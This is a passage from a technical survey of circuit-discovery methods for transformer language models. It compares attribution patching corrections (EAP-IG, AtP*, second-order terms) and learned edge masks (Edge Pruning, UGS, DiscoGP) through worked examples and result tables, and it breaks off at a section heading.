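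The earlier OR gate illustrates a possible further reason. EAP and exact patching both score its two edges at 0, although the output needs one of them. Along EAP-IG's path, the values on both edges would grow together from 0 to 1. The output would rise until each value reached 0.5, then stay flat. The average gradient is 0.5 for each edge (0.4 with EAP-IG's five steps), so EAP-IG would keep both. A score of 0.5 is a worse estimate of exact patching than EAP's 0, but it leads to a circuit that works.

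If this argument is right, EAP-IG should do best where a model has redundant parts. The evidence doesn't clearly support that. On the indirect-object task, whose backup heads are the best-known case of redundancy, exact patching found much more faithful circuits than EAP-IG did.

### What the scores add up to

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that with enough steps, the scores of the input's parts add up to the total change in the output. Whether EAP-IG also satisfies it depends on the integration path.

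In the cube of edge masks, the natural path is the diagonal, where every mask has the same value t. It runs from the fully corrupted corner at t = 0 to the clean corner at t = 1. As t increases, the metric F changes at a rate equal to the sum of its slopes with respect to the separate masks. Therefore

F(**1**) − F(**0**) = Σ_e (average of ∂F/∂z_e along the diagonal)

If each edge's score were its average slope along the diagonal, the scores would add up to the difference between the clean and corrupted metrics.

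EAP-IG instead blends only the token embeddings and leaves every mask at 1, so each component computes a new output from the blend. That output may lie far from the straight line between the component's clean and corrupted values. Only the embedding moves in a straight line, so completeness holds for the edges that leave the embedding, and with enough steps their scores alone add up to the total effect. The scores of later edges are not part of this sum and have no fixed total.

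A chain of two edges shows the practical difference. Suppose the embedding feeds component A, A copies its input to the output, and the corrupted values are zero. In terms of the edge masks, F = z₁z₂. Along the diagonal z₁ = z₂, each edge has an average slope of 0.5, and the two slopes add up to the total effect of 1. EAP-IG gives each edge a score of 1, and these sum to 2 because the same signal crosses both edges. Exact patching also gives each edge 1, since cutting either one stops the signal. Scores that sum to the total effect would understate the effect of cutting either edge alone, and the error would grow with the length of the chain.

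EAP-IG can detect redundancy because components that work in parallel change together, but it doesn't divide the credit among edges in series. Researchers can use its scores to rank edges, but not to measure each edge's share of the behaviour.

Other researchers have interpolated activations instead of inputs. Marks and colleagues blend each component's clean and corrupted outputs. They must do this one layer at a time, because changing an early layer changes the later ones, so their method takes longer in deeper models. It performed about as well as EAP-IG. Miller and colleagues blend every component at once, which brings their method closer to the diagonal. EAP-IG outperformed it on every task except the indirect-object task.

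### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues looked for cases where attribution patching misses important components and corrected the calculation in those cases. Their method, AtP*, scores components at each token position rather than the edges between them. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

The first correction deals with queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax that sets the attention weights. AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. For queries, the procedure is:

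1. Run the corrupted prompt and store its queries.
2. Combine them with the keys from the clean prompt to get the attention weights that each patch would produce.
3. Subtract the clean attention weights.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights.

In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, AtP* uses the true fall of 0.49 instead of the 0.045 that the slope predicts. Any remaining error comes from the network after the attention weights.

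Keys are harder to correct for, because each key affects the attention weights of all later queries. Recomputing those weights separately for each key would take time that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key leaves the other keys' weights in the same proportions to one another, so they can simply be rescaled. If three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first falls to 0.2, the others must rise to 0.48 and 0.32. With rescaling, the time grows only with the square of the length, and the correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a factual-recall prompt in Pythia-12B, the correction removed most of the false negatives among the attention components.

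### Breaking up cancellations

The second correction in AtP* is for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues call it GradDrop and describe it as dropout on the backward pass, although it involves no randomness. For each layer in turn, they set the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and recompute every score. They then add up the absolute values of the L scores, one for each layer, and divide by L − 1. (The divisor is not L because dropping a component's own layer always gives it a score of zero.)

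In the earlier case, the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, but the linear approximation puts the indirect effect at −0.99, so the score is 0.01 instead of 0.10. If the model has 12 layers and the indirect route runs through only one of them, dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. These scores add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10.

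The exact match is a coincidence, since the same calculation gives 0.053 with 24 layers. GradDrop makes a cancellation less likely to hide a component, but it doesn't estimate the component's effect. That is enough for Kramár and colleagues, because they then patch the top-scoring components exactly. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another.

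### Bounding what the scores missed

Even corrected scores can miss something, and exact patches of the top components won't reveal it. Kramár and colleagues therefore added a check on the remaining components. They patch a random subset of components all at once, including each with probability p, and repeat this many times with new subsets. The estimated effect of a component n is

(average effect of subsets with n) − (average effect of subsets without n)

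If effects add up, this difference on average equals the effect of n. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect of any component outside the top 1,024. In causal terms, this is a randomised experiment that tests thousands of treatments at once.

When pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by p times the sum of n's interactions. This biases estimates of single patches, but it can be useful because a larger p makes redundant components visible. In the OR gate, random subsets with p = 0.5 give each edge an estimated effect of 0.5, the same value that EAP-IG approaches with many steps. A small p keeps the estimates close to exact patching.

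Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well AtP* ranks components, not how well it estimates the size of effects, and most of their tests used single pairs of prompts. They discuss extending it to edges but tested it only on components.

### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in a component's activation and g is the gradient at the starting point, then

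exact change = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The matrix can be very large, but the formula needs only its product with δ. To get this, one multiplies g by δ, which gives a single number, and runs a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ, the Hessian-vector product, and its dot product with δ supplies the missing term. The remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the length of δ, so the correction works best for small changes.

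The same quantities give a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

The correction is small when R is close to 0, so the first-order estimate is probably sound. When R is close to 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could change its sign.

In the tanh example, the second derivative adds 0.088 to the original score of 0.030, giving 0.118, still less than an eighth of the true 0.995. The correction fails because the slope and curvature at the clean end are both too small to predict the steep part further on. However, R is about 3, which clearly marks the edge as unreliable. In the OR gate, both derivatives are zero at the clean end, so the correction adds nothing. The edges are still flagged because Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite when the first-order estimate is zero.

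A multi-step version handles large changes better. It divides δ into K equal parts and recomputes the gradient and second-order term at the start of each part. The error bound falls with the square of K. Five steps on the tanh curve give 0.977.

### The results in full

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, using the error measure from the previous section. The table gives the percentage error for seven of their 14 combinations of model and task. The last column gives the error for integrated gradients applied to each head separately. This is more direct than EAP-IG because it changes only one head's activation at a time.

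| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Ten averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Greater-Than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
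| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The headline 82% reduction in error on Llama-3.1 8B comes from five steps on the indirect-object task. On factual recall, the same model's error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. For Pythia-410M on indirect objects, a single step more than doubled the error, because the change in activation was too large for a quadratic to approximate accurately.

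Zhang and Wang write that a single step reduces this top-five error by 72% to 90% for attention heads. In their top-five results, however, the reductions range from 4% to 92%, even excluding the case where the error grew. The 72% to 90% range matches a separate table of median errors over all heads, most of which have small effects and are easier to approximate. The 92% is also doubtful because it comes from Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, and in a note to the table Zhang and Wang attribute that row's missing entries to Gemma's tokeniser being incompatible with the task.

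Averaging the gradient along a single head's path and the multi-step correction should both converge on the exact effect as the number of points or steps grows. In the factual recall results on Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree almost perfectly, yet both differ from exact patching by about 40%. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, raising the number of averaged gradients from 10 to 35 left the error at about 18%. Error from leftover curvature would shrink with more steps, so it can't easily explain these gaps. It seems more likely that the gradient methods and exact patching differ in some detail of what they measure.

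With the same number of backward passes, the multi-step correction and averaged gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was slightly better on the other two. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using several points along the path, and the second derivative adds little.

The corrections barely change the overall ranking of heads, but they can change whether a particular head is included in a circuit. In GPT-2, one second-order step moved the repeated-name head that attribution patching had missed up from 27th to 12th place. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had already marked it for correction. On GPT-2's Greater-Than task, five steps increased the overlap with the exact top five heads from 70% to 83%. Most of the circuits also improved on the *MIB* benchmark.

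The reliability score catches most of the bad estimates but also flags many acceptable ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose error exceeded half the true effect. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged components did not have errors that large. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, with 28% of the computation.

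### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang ran a further test that supports their claim that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patch. When they corrected MLP neurons using only the curvature of the activation function, the error rose above 750%.

For neurons, however, the activation function must account for most of the error. The exact effect of patching a neuron is the same just before its activation function as just after it, and nothing else lies between the two points. Yet in Pythia-410M, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. They therefore score neurons after the function.

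The chain rule explains the apparent conflict. If the neuron's output is f(z) and M is the metric, the second derivative of M with respect to z is

M″·f′(z)² + M′·f″(z)

The local part of the curvature is f″ multiplied by M′, the gradient at the neuron's output, but Zhang and Wang's formula for the local correction uses only f″. M′ varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the near-zero correlation they found between f″ and the full curvature is not surprising and doesn't show that local corrections can't work. Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing for the outputs of attention heads, which have no activation function of their own.

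Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP* has a similar weakness. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* cut the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while one second-order step cut it to 1.0%. But they scored the heads' outputs, whereas AtP*'s main correction is for queries and keys. They also had to write their own version of AtP*. They describe GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation region changes, which isn't how Kramár and colleagues define it.

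### One component or all at once

The theory behind the second-order correction treats each component separately. To be fast, though, the method has to correct all of them together, and Zhang and Wang describe doing this by computing one Hessian-vector product for the whole network and reading off each component's part. Component i then receives

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ (over all other components j)

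Only the first term applies when patching i separately. The rest comes from i's interactions with every other component. In the two-edge chain, F = z₁z₂, the separate correction is zero and each edge keeps its exact score of 1. The joint correction lowers each score to 0.5, so the two scores add up to the total effect, as they did on the diagonal of the mask cube.

The joint version can still be useful, since interactions matter for circuits, but the error bounds for single patches don't cover it. The separate version has little practical purpose, because correcting one component takes at least one extra backward pass, which uses more compute than the single forward pass needed to patch it exactly.

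One clear advantage of second derivatives is that they work with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the clean point but whose curvature is not. In the earlier example, where the right name had a probability of 0.9 and the true divergence was 0.059, the second-order estimate is ½ × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.045. Zhang and Wang did not include KL divergence among the five metrics they tested.

In NOTEARS, a second-order expansion gives the exact effect of deleting an edge on the squared error, because that error is quadratic in the weights. At the least-squares minimum the gradient is zero, so deleting an edge from X to Y with weight w, while keeping the other weights fixed, raises the loss by ½w² times the variance of X. The 0.3 threshold in NOTEARS depends only on the size of w, so it can remove an edge that affects the loss more than one it keeps. In a transformer, the same expansion always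 leaves a remainder, so it can be badly wrong.

### Newer alternatives

Several methods change the backward pass instead of adding points or derivatives. Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes credit for the output back through the network, using a different rule for each type of layer. Zhang and Wang say RelP finds more faithful circuits, but they leave it out of their tests because it works at a different level of detail. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, modifies the softmax's backward pass so that shifts of attention between tokens don't hide an effect. It lowered the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, but raised the error for the top five heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

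EAP-GP, also from 2025, keeps EAP-IG's averaging but uses a path that avoids flat regions. Guided-AP, a 2026 method from Zhang, Zheng and Wang, makes a small number of exact patches, uses them to estimate how attribution patching tends to err, and corrects the remaining scores accordingly.

The most radical proposal, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), scores components without corrupted prompts because the choice of corrupted prompt can change the circuit. Its spectral circuit analysis uses several paraphrases of each clean prompt and takes gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. It averages the gradients over paraphrases and stacks the results for different prompts into one matrix for each layer's attention heads and another for its MLP. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the gradients vary most, and the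 method keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the total. A head or MLP matrix scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and the gradients in its block point the same way across prompts.

Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The ten heads their method ranked highest for indirect objects in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. However, the method ranks only whole heads and MLP matrices, so it doesn't show how they connect. Its formula also discards the overall size of the gradients in each block. Multiplying all of a block's gradients by 1,000 would leave its scores unchanged, so a block with a consistent but negligible influence on the output could rank highly. The usual test of the ranking still requires corrupted prompts, because it replaces activations with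 corrupted ones.

### Matching the repair to the error

Recomputing the softmax is the obvious choice for saturated attention, because it takes little compute and replaces the linear approximation with an exact calculation at the step that causes the error. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components, and for neurons they use plain attribution patching, scored after the activation function.

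When the response is flat further downstream, gradients are needed at several points. EAP-IG computes them for every edge at once, so it is more practical for a whole circuit. Zhang and Wang recommend a single second-order step for models of 8 billion parameters or more, but that step can overshoot badly, so it is safer to use the reliability score to choose which components to patch exactly. Exact patching should also follow GradDrop, whose scores can reveal a cancelled component but don't measure its effect.

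Redundant edges need a different kind of method because the true effect of patching one alone is close to zero, so estimating that effect more accurately doesn't help. EAP-IG and random subsets can detect such edges because both change many components together, but neither determines whether the circuit needs both edges or only one.

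## Learning the edge masks by gradient descent

Mask learning adjusts the masks on all edges together, so it can handle redundant edges that one-at-a-time measurements miss. Like NOTEARS, it optimizes a real number for each edge until the values converge, then rounds them to a graph. No other family of circuit-discovery methods is a continuous relaxation in this full sense.

### Subnetwork probing

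The method comes from work on whether language models encode properties such as parts of speech. Researchers often test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so its success may reveal little about the model. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead froze the weights of BERT, a 2018 language model, and learned which of them to set to zero. Beyond that, they trained only a classification head on top.

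As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the search on models with random weights, where a good probe should fail. On named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations), the subnetwork scored 87.9 in the trained model and 30.8 in the fully random one. An ordinary probe with one hidden layer scored 84.8 and 53.3. They conclude that subnetworks are better at finding what a model encodes and less able to learn the task themselves. The part-of-speech tagging results don't support the second claim, because the subnetwork scored slightly higher than the ordinary probe in the random models too.

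Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits. They dropped the classification head, trained the masks to minimize the KL divergence from the full model's output, and replaced masked activations with corrupted activations instead of zero. Each mask covered a whole component, so a circuit included every edge between two retained components. The adapted method did worse than ACDC in their tests.

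### Why the masks are random

Giving every edge an adjustable mask and penalizing open edges doesn't usually produce a circuit. In the earlier example, the model gives the right name a probability of 0.9, and removing one edge lowers the logit difference by 1. Suppose a partly closed mask lowers it in proportion to how far the mask is closed, and the penalty for an open edge is 0.05.

| Mask | KL divergence | Price | Total |
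|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 0.54 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The best mask value is 0.54, which doesn't correspond to any circuit because an edge is either in a circuit or not. The divergence is nearly flat close to the full model, so lowering the mask slightly from 1 barely increases it but reduces the penalty. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) warn that masks can settle at the best strength for each edge instead of going to 0 or 1.

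Learning a probability for each edge avoids the problem. If the mask is 1 with probability θ and otherwise 0, the expected total is 0.059(1 − θ) + 0.05θ. This is linear in θ and lowest at θ = 1, so the method keeps the edge, which is better than removing it. For any number of edges with independent draws, the expected loss is linear in each probability separately, so some setting with every probability at 0 or 1 always attains the minimum. The relaxed problem therefore has the same minimum as the search over subsets, although gradient descent may not find it.

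A draw of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so most methods use the hard-concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2017:

s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

u is a random number between 0 and 1, and θ is now a learned parameter that can take any real value. The temperature β controls how sharply the draws of s cluster near 0 and 1. The second line stretches s slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it, which makes exact zeros and ones common. With θ = 0 and a typical β of 0.66, the mask is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. Raising θ to 3 makes it exactly 1 in about 80% of draws. Because all the randomness is in u, z is an ordinary function of θ and the backward pass can go through it.

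### Edge Pruning step by step

Bhaskar and colleagues named their method Edge Pruning. It leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt to get the target distribution, and on the corrupted prompt to store every component's output.
2. Draw a mask for every edge from a hard-concrete distribution. (Their version places the temperature slightly differently.)
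3. Run the clean prompt again. Build each component's input from all the earlier outputs, mixing the clean and corrupted version of each according to its edge's mask.
4. Add the KL divergence from the full model to the sparsity term, and update the mask parameters by gradient descent.
5. Repeat for 3,000 steps with batches of 32 prompts, then round each mask to 0 or 1.

Step 3 requires a change to the architecture. The residual stream holds only a running total, but each component now needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the software has to store each output separately. This takes more memory than masking whole components.

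The target in the sparsity term rises steadily from zero over the first 2,500 steps. Runs usually end with a sparsity slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues often set the final target above 1, even though no circuit can be that sparse.

High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave each component its own mask and multiplied it by the masks on the component's outgoing edges. Setting the mask of one first-layer head in GPT-2 small to zero removes 409 edges at once.

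For the final rounding, they average all the mask values and use the average as the share of edges to keep. They search for the cutoff that keeps exactly that share. This cutoff usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero in EAP, but it works in Edge Pruning because that method takes thousands of gradients, nearly all of them with some masks closed. In the example above, the slope of the divergence with respect to the logit difference has a magnitude of 0.055 once the difference has fallen by 0.5, and 0.132 once it has fallen by 1. The divergence gradient therefore opposes closing an important edge's mask more strongly as the mask closes, but has little effect on the mask of an unimportant edge.

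### Where the likeness to NOTEARS ends

Both methods increase the penalty for violating their constraint during the search, but NOTEARS continues until its cycle measure is almost zero, because a graph with cycles is not a valid answer. In Edge Pruning, the sparsity target may be impossible to meet. The multipliers only push the masks towards closing, and the rounding step determines how many edges remain.

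Both problems are non-convex. The non-convexity comes from the acyclicity constraint in NOTEARS, not the score, and from the divergence in circuit discovery, where the sparsity constraint is simple because it only limits the average of the masks.

Both methods also end with a threshold. Rounding should do less damage in Edge Pruning than the 0.3 cutoff does in NOTEARS, because hard-concrete sampling has already pushed most masks close to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues evaluate their circuits after rounding, so their results include any damage it causes.

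DCDI is a closer match than NOTEARS, since its sparsity term counts expected edges, as Edge Pruning's does.

### Results on GPT-2 small and compiled programs

The main comparison uses the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. All three methods removed about 96.6% of the edges, leaving circuits of roughly 1,100 edges. The table gives each circuit's KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better.

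| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The ACDC and EAP circuits both did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Using more examples did not help EAP, which suggests its errors here come from the linear approximation or interactions between edges rather than a noisy sample.

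Edge Pruning has one advantage in this comparison because it minimises the same divergence that the table reports, which EAP can't do. Its lead also depends on the task. On a version with a single template and on a task about gendered pronouns, Edge Pruning was no more than competitive at moderate sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time, or with a linear approximation, is good enough for such simple tasks. With 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness using less than half as many edges. The researchers measured this on prompts not used in the search, which earlier work had not done.

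Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the circuits of the resulting models are known exactly. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two such models, one that reverses a list and one that reports the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. These experiments replaced removed edges with zeros instead of corrupted values. On the list-reversing model, the sparsity term could easily be too weak or too strong at first, and lengthening training to 6,000 steps fixed this. A researcher who doesn't know the true circuit has less to guide such adjustments.

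### A model with 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code language model with about 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They used prompts containing an instruction to find one circuit and prompts containing three worked examples to find another, then tested both circuits on both kinds of prompt.

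| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within three percentage points of its accuracy on the prompts used to find it. Agreement on individual prompts is weaker, with the instruction circuit giving the same answer as the model 90% of the time. If every answer was either "True" or "False", only the model was right on about 6.4% of prompts and only the circuit was right on about 3.6%, so these disagreements partly cancel in the overall accuracy.

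The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The cross-tests support that conclusion, but a circuit for an unrelated task would be a better baseline than random edges, since some edges may be necessary for any sensible output.

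A circuit of 1,000 edges is still hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one pair of connected heads. The first attends from an operator, such as "and", to the token before it. The second attends from the operand after the operator back to the operator, where it reads the first head's result. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the pair works out the value of the expression and that, for nested expressions, the model predicts the inner value and checks it later.

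### Two edges that do the same job

The effect of redundancy on each method is easiest to see in a network with two edges and the output

F = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

F is 1 if either edge is open and 0 if both are closed. The earlier OR gate had the same values at the corners but had a kink between them. This smooth version is the expected output of any OR gate whose two edges are open independently with probabilities z₁ and z₂, so a method that learns probabilities works with this function.

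With both edges open, the gradient and exact patching again score each edge 0, and greedy removal keeps whichever edge it tests second. Along the diagonal z₁ = z₂ = t, the slope of F with respect to either mask is 1 − t, which averages ½.

For a learned mask, let the loss be 1 − F plus a price of 0.1 for each open edge:

(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + 0.1(z₁ + z₂)

The loss is 1 with both edges closed, 0.2 with both open, and 0.1 with exactly one open. When both edges start open, the penalty on open edges lowers both masks until they reach 0.9, where the two loss terms balance. But this balance is unstable. If z₁ is slightly larger than z₂, the second edge matters a little less and the first a little more, so z₂ falls further and z₁ rises. The difference grows until one mask is at 1 and the other at 0, with random draws determining which edge stays open.

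| Method | Score of each edge | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, both edges open | 0 | Neither |
| Gradient, both edges open | 0 | Neither |
| Gradient averaged along the diagonal | ½ | Both |
| Greedy removal | None | Whichever it tests second |
| Learned mask | None | Either one |

Mask learning finds a working circuit of the smallest size, but it doesn't show that there are two. Similarly, when Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds, the circuits were about equally faithful, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable variation between repeated runs of ACDC.

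### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson's method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), is closer to exact patching. It learns a probability θ for each edge and usually draws a mask of exactly 0 or 1. With probability θ(1 − θ), it instead draws the mask uniformly between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.5, for example, 25% of draws are uniform, and 0 and 1 get 37.5% each.

An edge's gradient comes only from the uniform draws. The exact effect of closing an edge equals the average slope of the loss as its mask goes from 0 to 1, and a uniform draw samples that slope at a random point. Over many draws, UGS therefore estimates the result of an exact patch. Unlike ordinary patching, UGS opens or closes the other edges at random, according to their own probabilities. In the two-edge example, UGS sometimes tests the first edge while the second is closed, so the first edge's effect isn't zero.

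The estimate is exact only if one edge at a time has a fractional mask. UGS gives many edges fractional masks at once, on the assumption that they interfere little with each other. This assumption is weakest at the start, when every θ is about 0.73 and, under the rule above, about a fifth of GPT-2 small's edges are fractional on each draw. It holds better as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, UGS found more faithful circuits than ACDC, EAP and hard-concrete edge masks at every size tested. One UGS circuit for the indirect-object task had 385 edges and a divergence of 0.220, while the smallest ACDC circuit of similar faithfulness had roughly twice as many edges. Li and Janson also penalize edges more heavily when they are attached to components with few other edges in the circuit. This helps to remove whole components, as Edge Pruning's component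 masks do.

The independent results from *MIB* are more mixed. The table uses CMD, the benchmark's measure of how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's. Lower values are better.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | UGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

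UGS learns the masks for many edges together, yet it never beats EAP-IG here and does clearly worse on multiple choice. One possible reason is that *MIB* treats each method's output as a ranking and cuts it at ten circuit sizes, while a mask trained at one level of sparsity need not rank edges well at others. The benchmark also omitted UGS for the larger models because UGS needed too much memory. Learned masks seem most useful for finding one small circuit for a varied set of prompts.

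### Pruning weights and edges together

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. DiscoGP samples masks of exactly 0 or 1 and trains them with the same straight-through estimator as DCDI, so circuit discovery and causal structure learning match exactly at this step.

Yu and colleagues replace removed edges with zeros. They argue that corrupted activations are too similar to clean ones for patching to be a strict test. On the indirect-object task, they measured an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the two (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The table shows GPT-2 small's accuracy on three tasks with only the edges each method chose, about 2.5% to 3% of the total.

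| Task | ACDC | DiscoGP, edges only |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| Indirect objects | 51.6% | 100% |
| Factual questions | 0.1% | 96.6% |

With weight masks as well, DiscoGP reached 98% or more on all three tasks while keeping less than 4% of the weights.

The table shows that ACDC's circuits depend on their corrupted background. This is a narrower conclusion than that of Yu and colleagues, who take ACDC's scores as evidence that its circuits don't really perform the tasks. ACDC selects edges while everything outside the circuit still supplies what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the sentence needs a name. Replacing those activations with zeros removes this shared information too. *MIB* likewise found that circuits do best when the search and the test use the same replacement values.

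DiscoGP also has a completeness term, which trains the rest of the model to fail at the task once the circuit is removed. In the two-edge example, a circuit that keeps only one edge leaves the other outside it, still able to perform the task. If the penalty for that is large enough, including both edges lowers the total loss. The measured benefit varied by task. On the agreement task, the model scored 21% without edge-only DiscoGP's circuit and 54.6% without ACDC's. On indirect objects, the scores were 57.5% and 50.6%, so removing ACDC's circuit was at least as damaging.

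### Does the mask find the model's own mechanism?

A search over thousands of masks might find a subnetwork that performs the task in a way the full model doesn't. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) relates this worry to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains subnetworks that can do a task without training. Edge masks are flexible enough to fit the data. Specifying 1,100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges takes nearly 7,000 bits, and Bhaskar and colleagues chose them using as few as 200 prompts. Cao and colleagues' control also shows that training a mask can find something useful in random layers. With BERT's embeddings intact but its encoder random, the subnetwork still scored 68 on named entities, though the embeddings and the trained head must account for part of that.

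Testing on new prompts rules out simple memorisation, but a mechanism different from the model's could generalise just as well. A better safeguard is to train the circuit to reproduce the model's output distribution instead of the correct answers. Li and Janson point out that no subnetwork can score better on this objective than the full model, so training favours keeping parts that hurt performance on this task but help on others.

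Yu and colleagues object that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for differences that have nothing to do with the task. They train DiscoGP to give a high probability to the model's top answer instead. Haider and colleagues' comparison shows that a circuit trained this way can behave very differently from the model. On the indirect-object task, the DiscoGP circuit had a logit difference of 8.75 and a KL divergence of 6.69, compared with 3.62 and 0.17 for Edge Pruning. GPT-2 small itself had an average logit difference of only 3.56 on this task in Wang and colleagues' data. KL divergence is therefore the better target when the aim is to describe what the model does.

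Haider and colleagues defend their own method by pointing to its replacement values. They argue that zeros and averages put the network in unfamiliar states, so pruning may find a way to compensate instead of the normal mechanism. Corrupted values push towards the wrong answer, so in their view the surviving components must distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. But their training loss also rewards a large gap between the right and wrong answers, and their indirect-object circuit had a logit difference of 5.01, which suggests some of the same exaggeration.

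Corrupted values can also distort the search. Li and Janson distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", where a replacement value misleads the rest of the network. Their optimal ablation method instead replaces each removed output with a constant that does as little harm as possible, and UGS can learn these constants along with the masks. With ordinary replacement values, optimised circuits had about 84% lower divergence than the hand-found indirect-object circuit, with fewer edges. With the learned constants, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Much of the apparent gain from optimisation may therefore come from keeping edges whose replacement values would do damage, rather than from finding important edges that people had missed. The learned constants also give the optimisation extra freedom, although they can't carry information about the particular prompt.

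Bhaskar and colleagues checked their circuits more directly by removing each edge from the circuit and, separately, from the full model. Whenever an edge mattered to the model, it also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, probably because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. The check covers only edges the mask kept, so it can't reveal a mechanism the mask left out. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the model computes its answer, and they recommend confirming any finding on the full model.

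### Screening with EAP before learning masks

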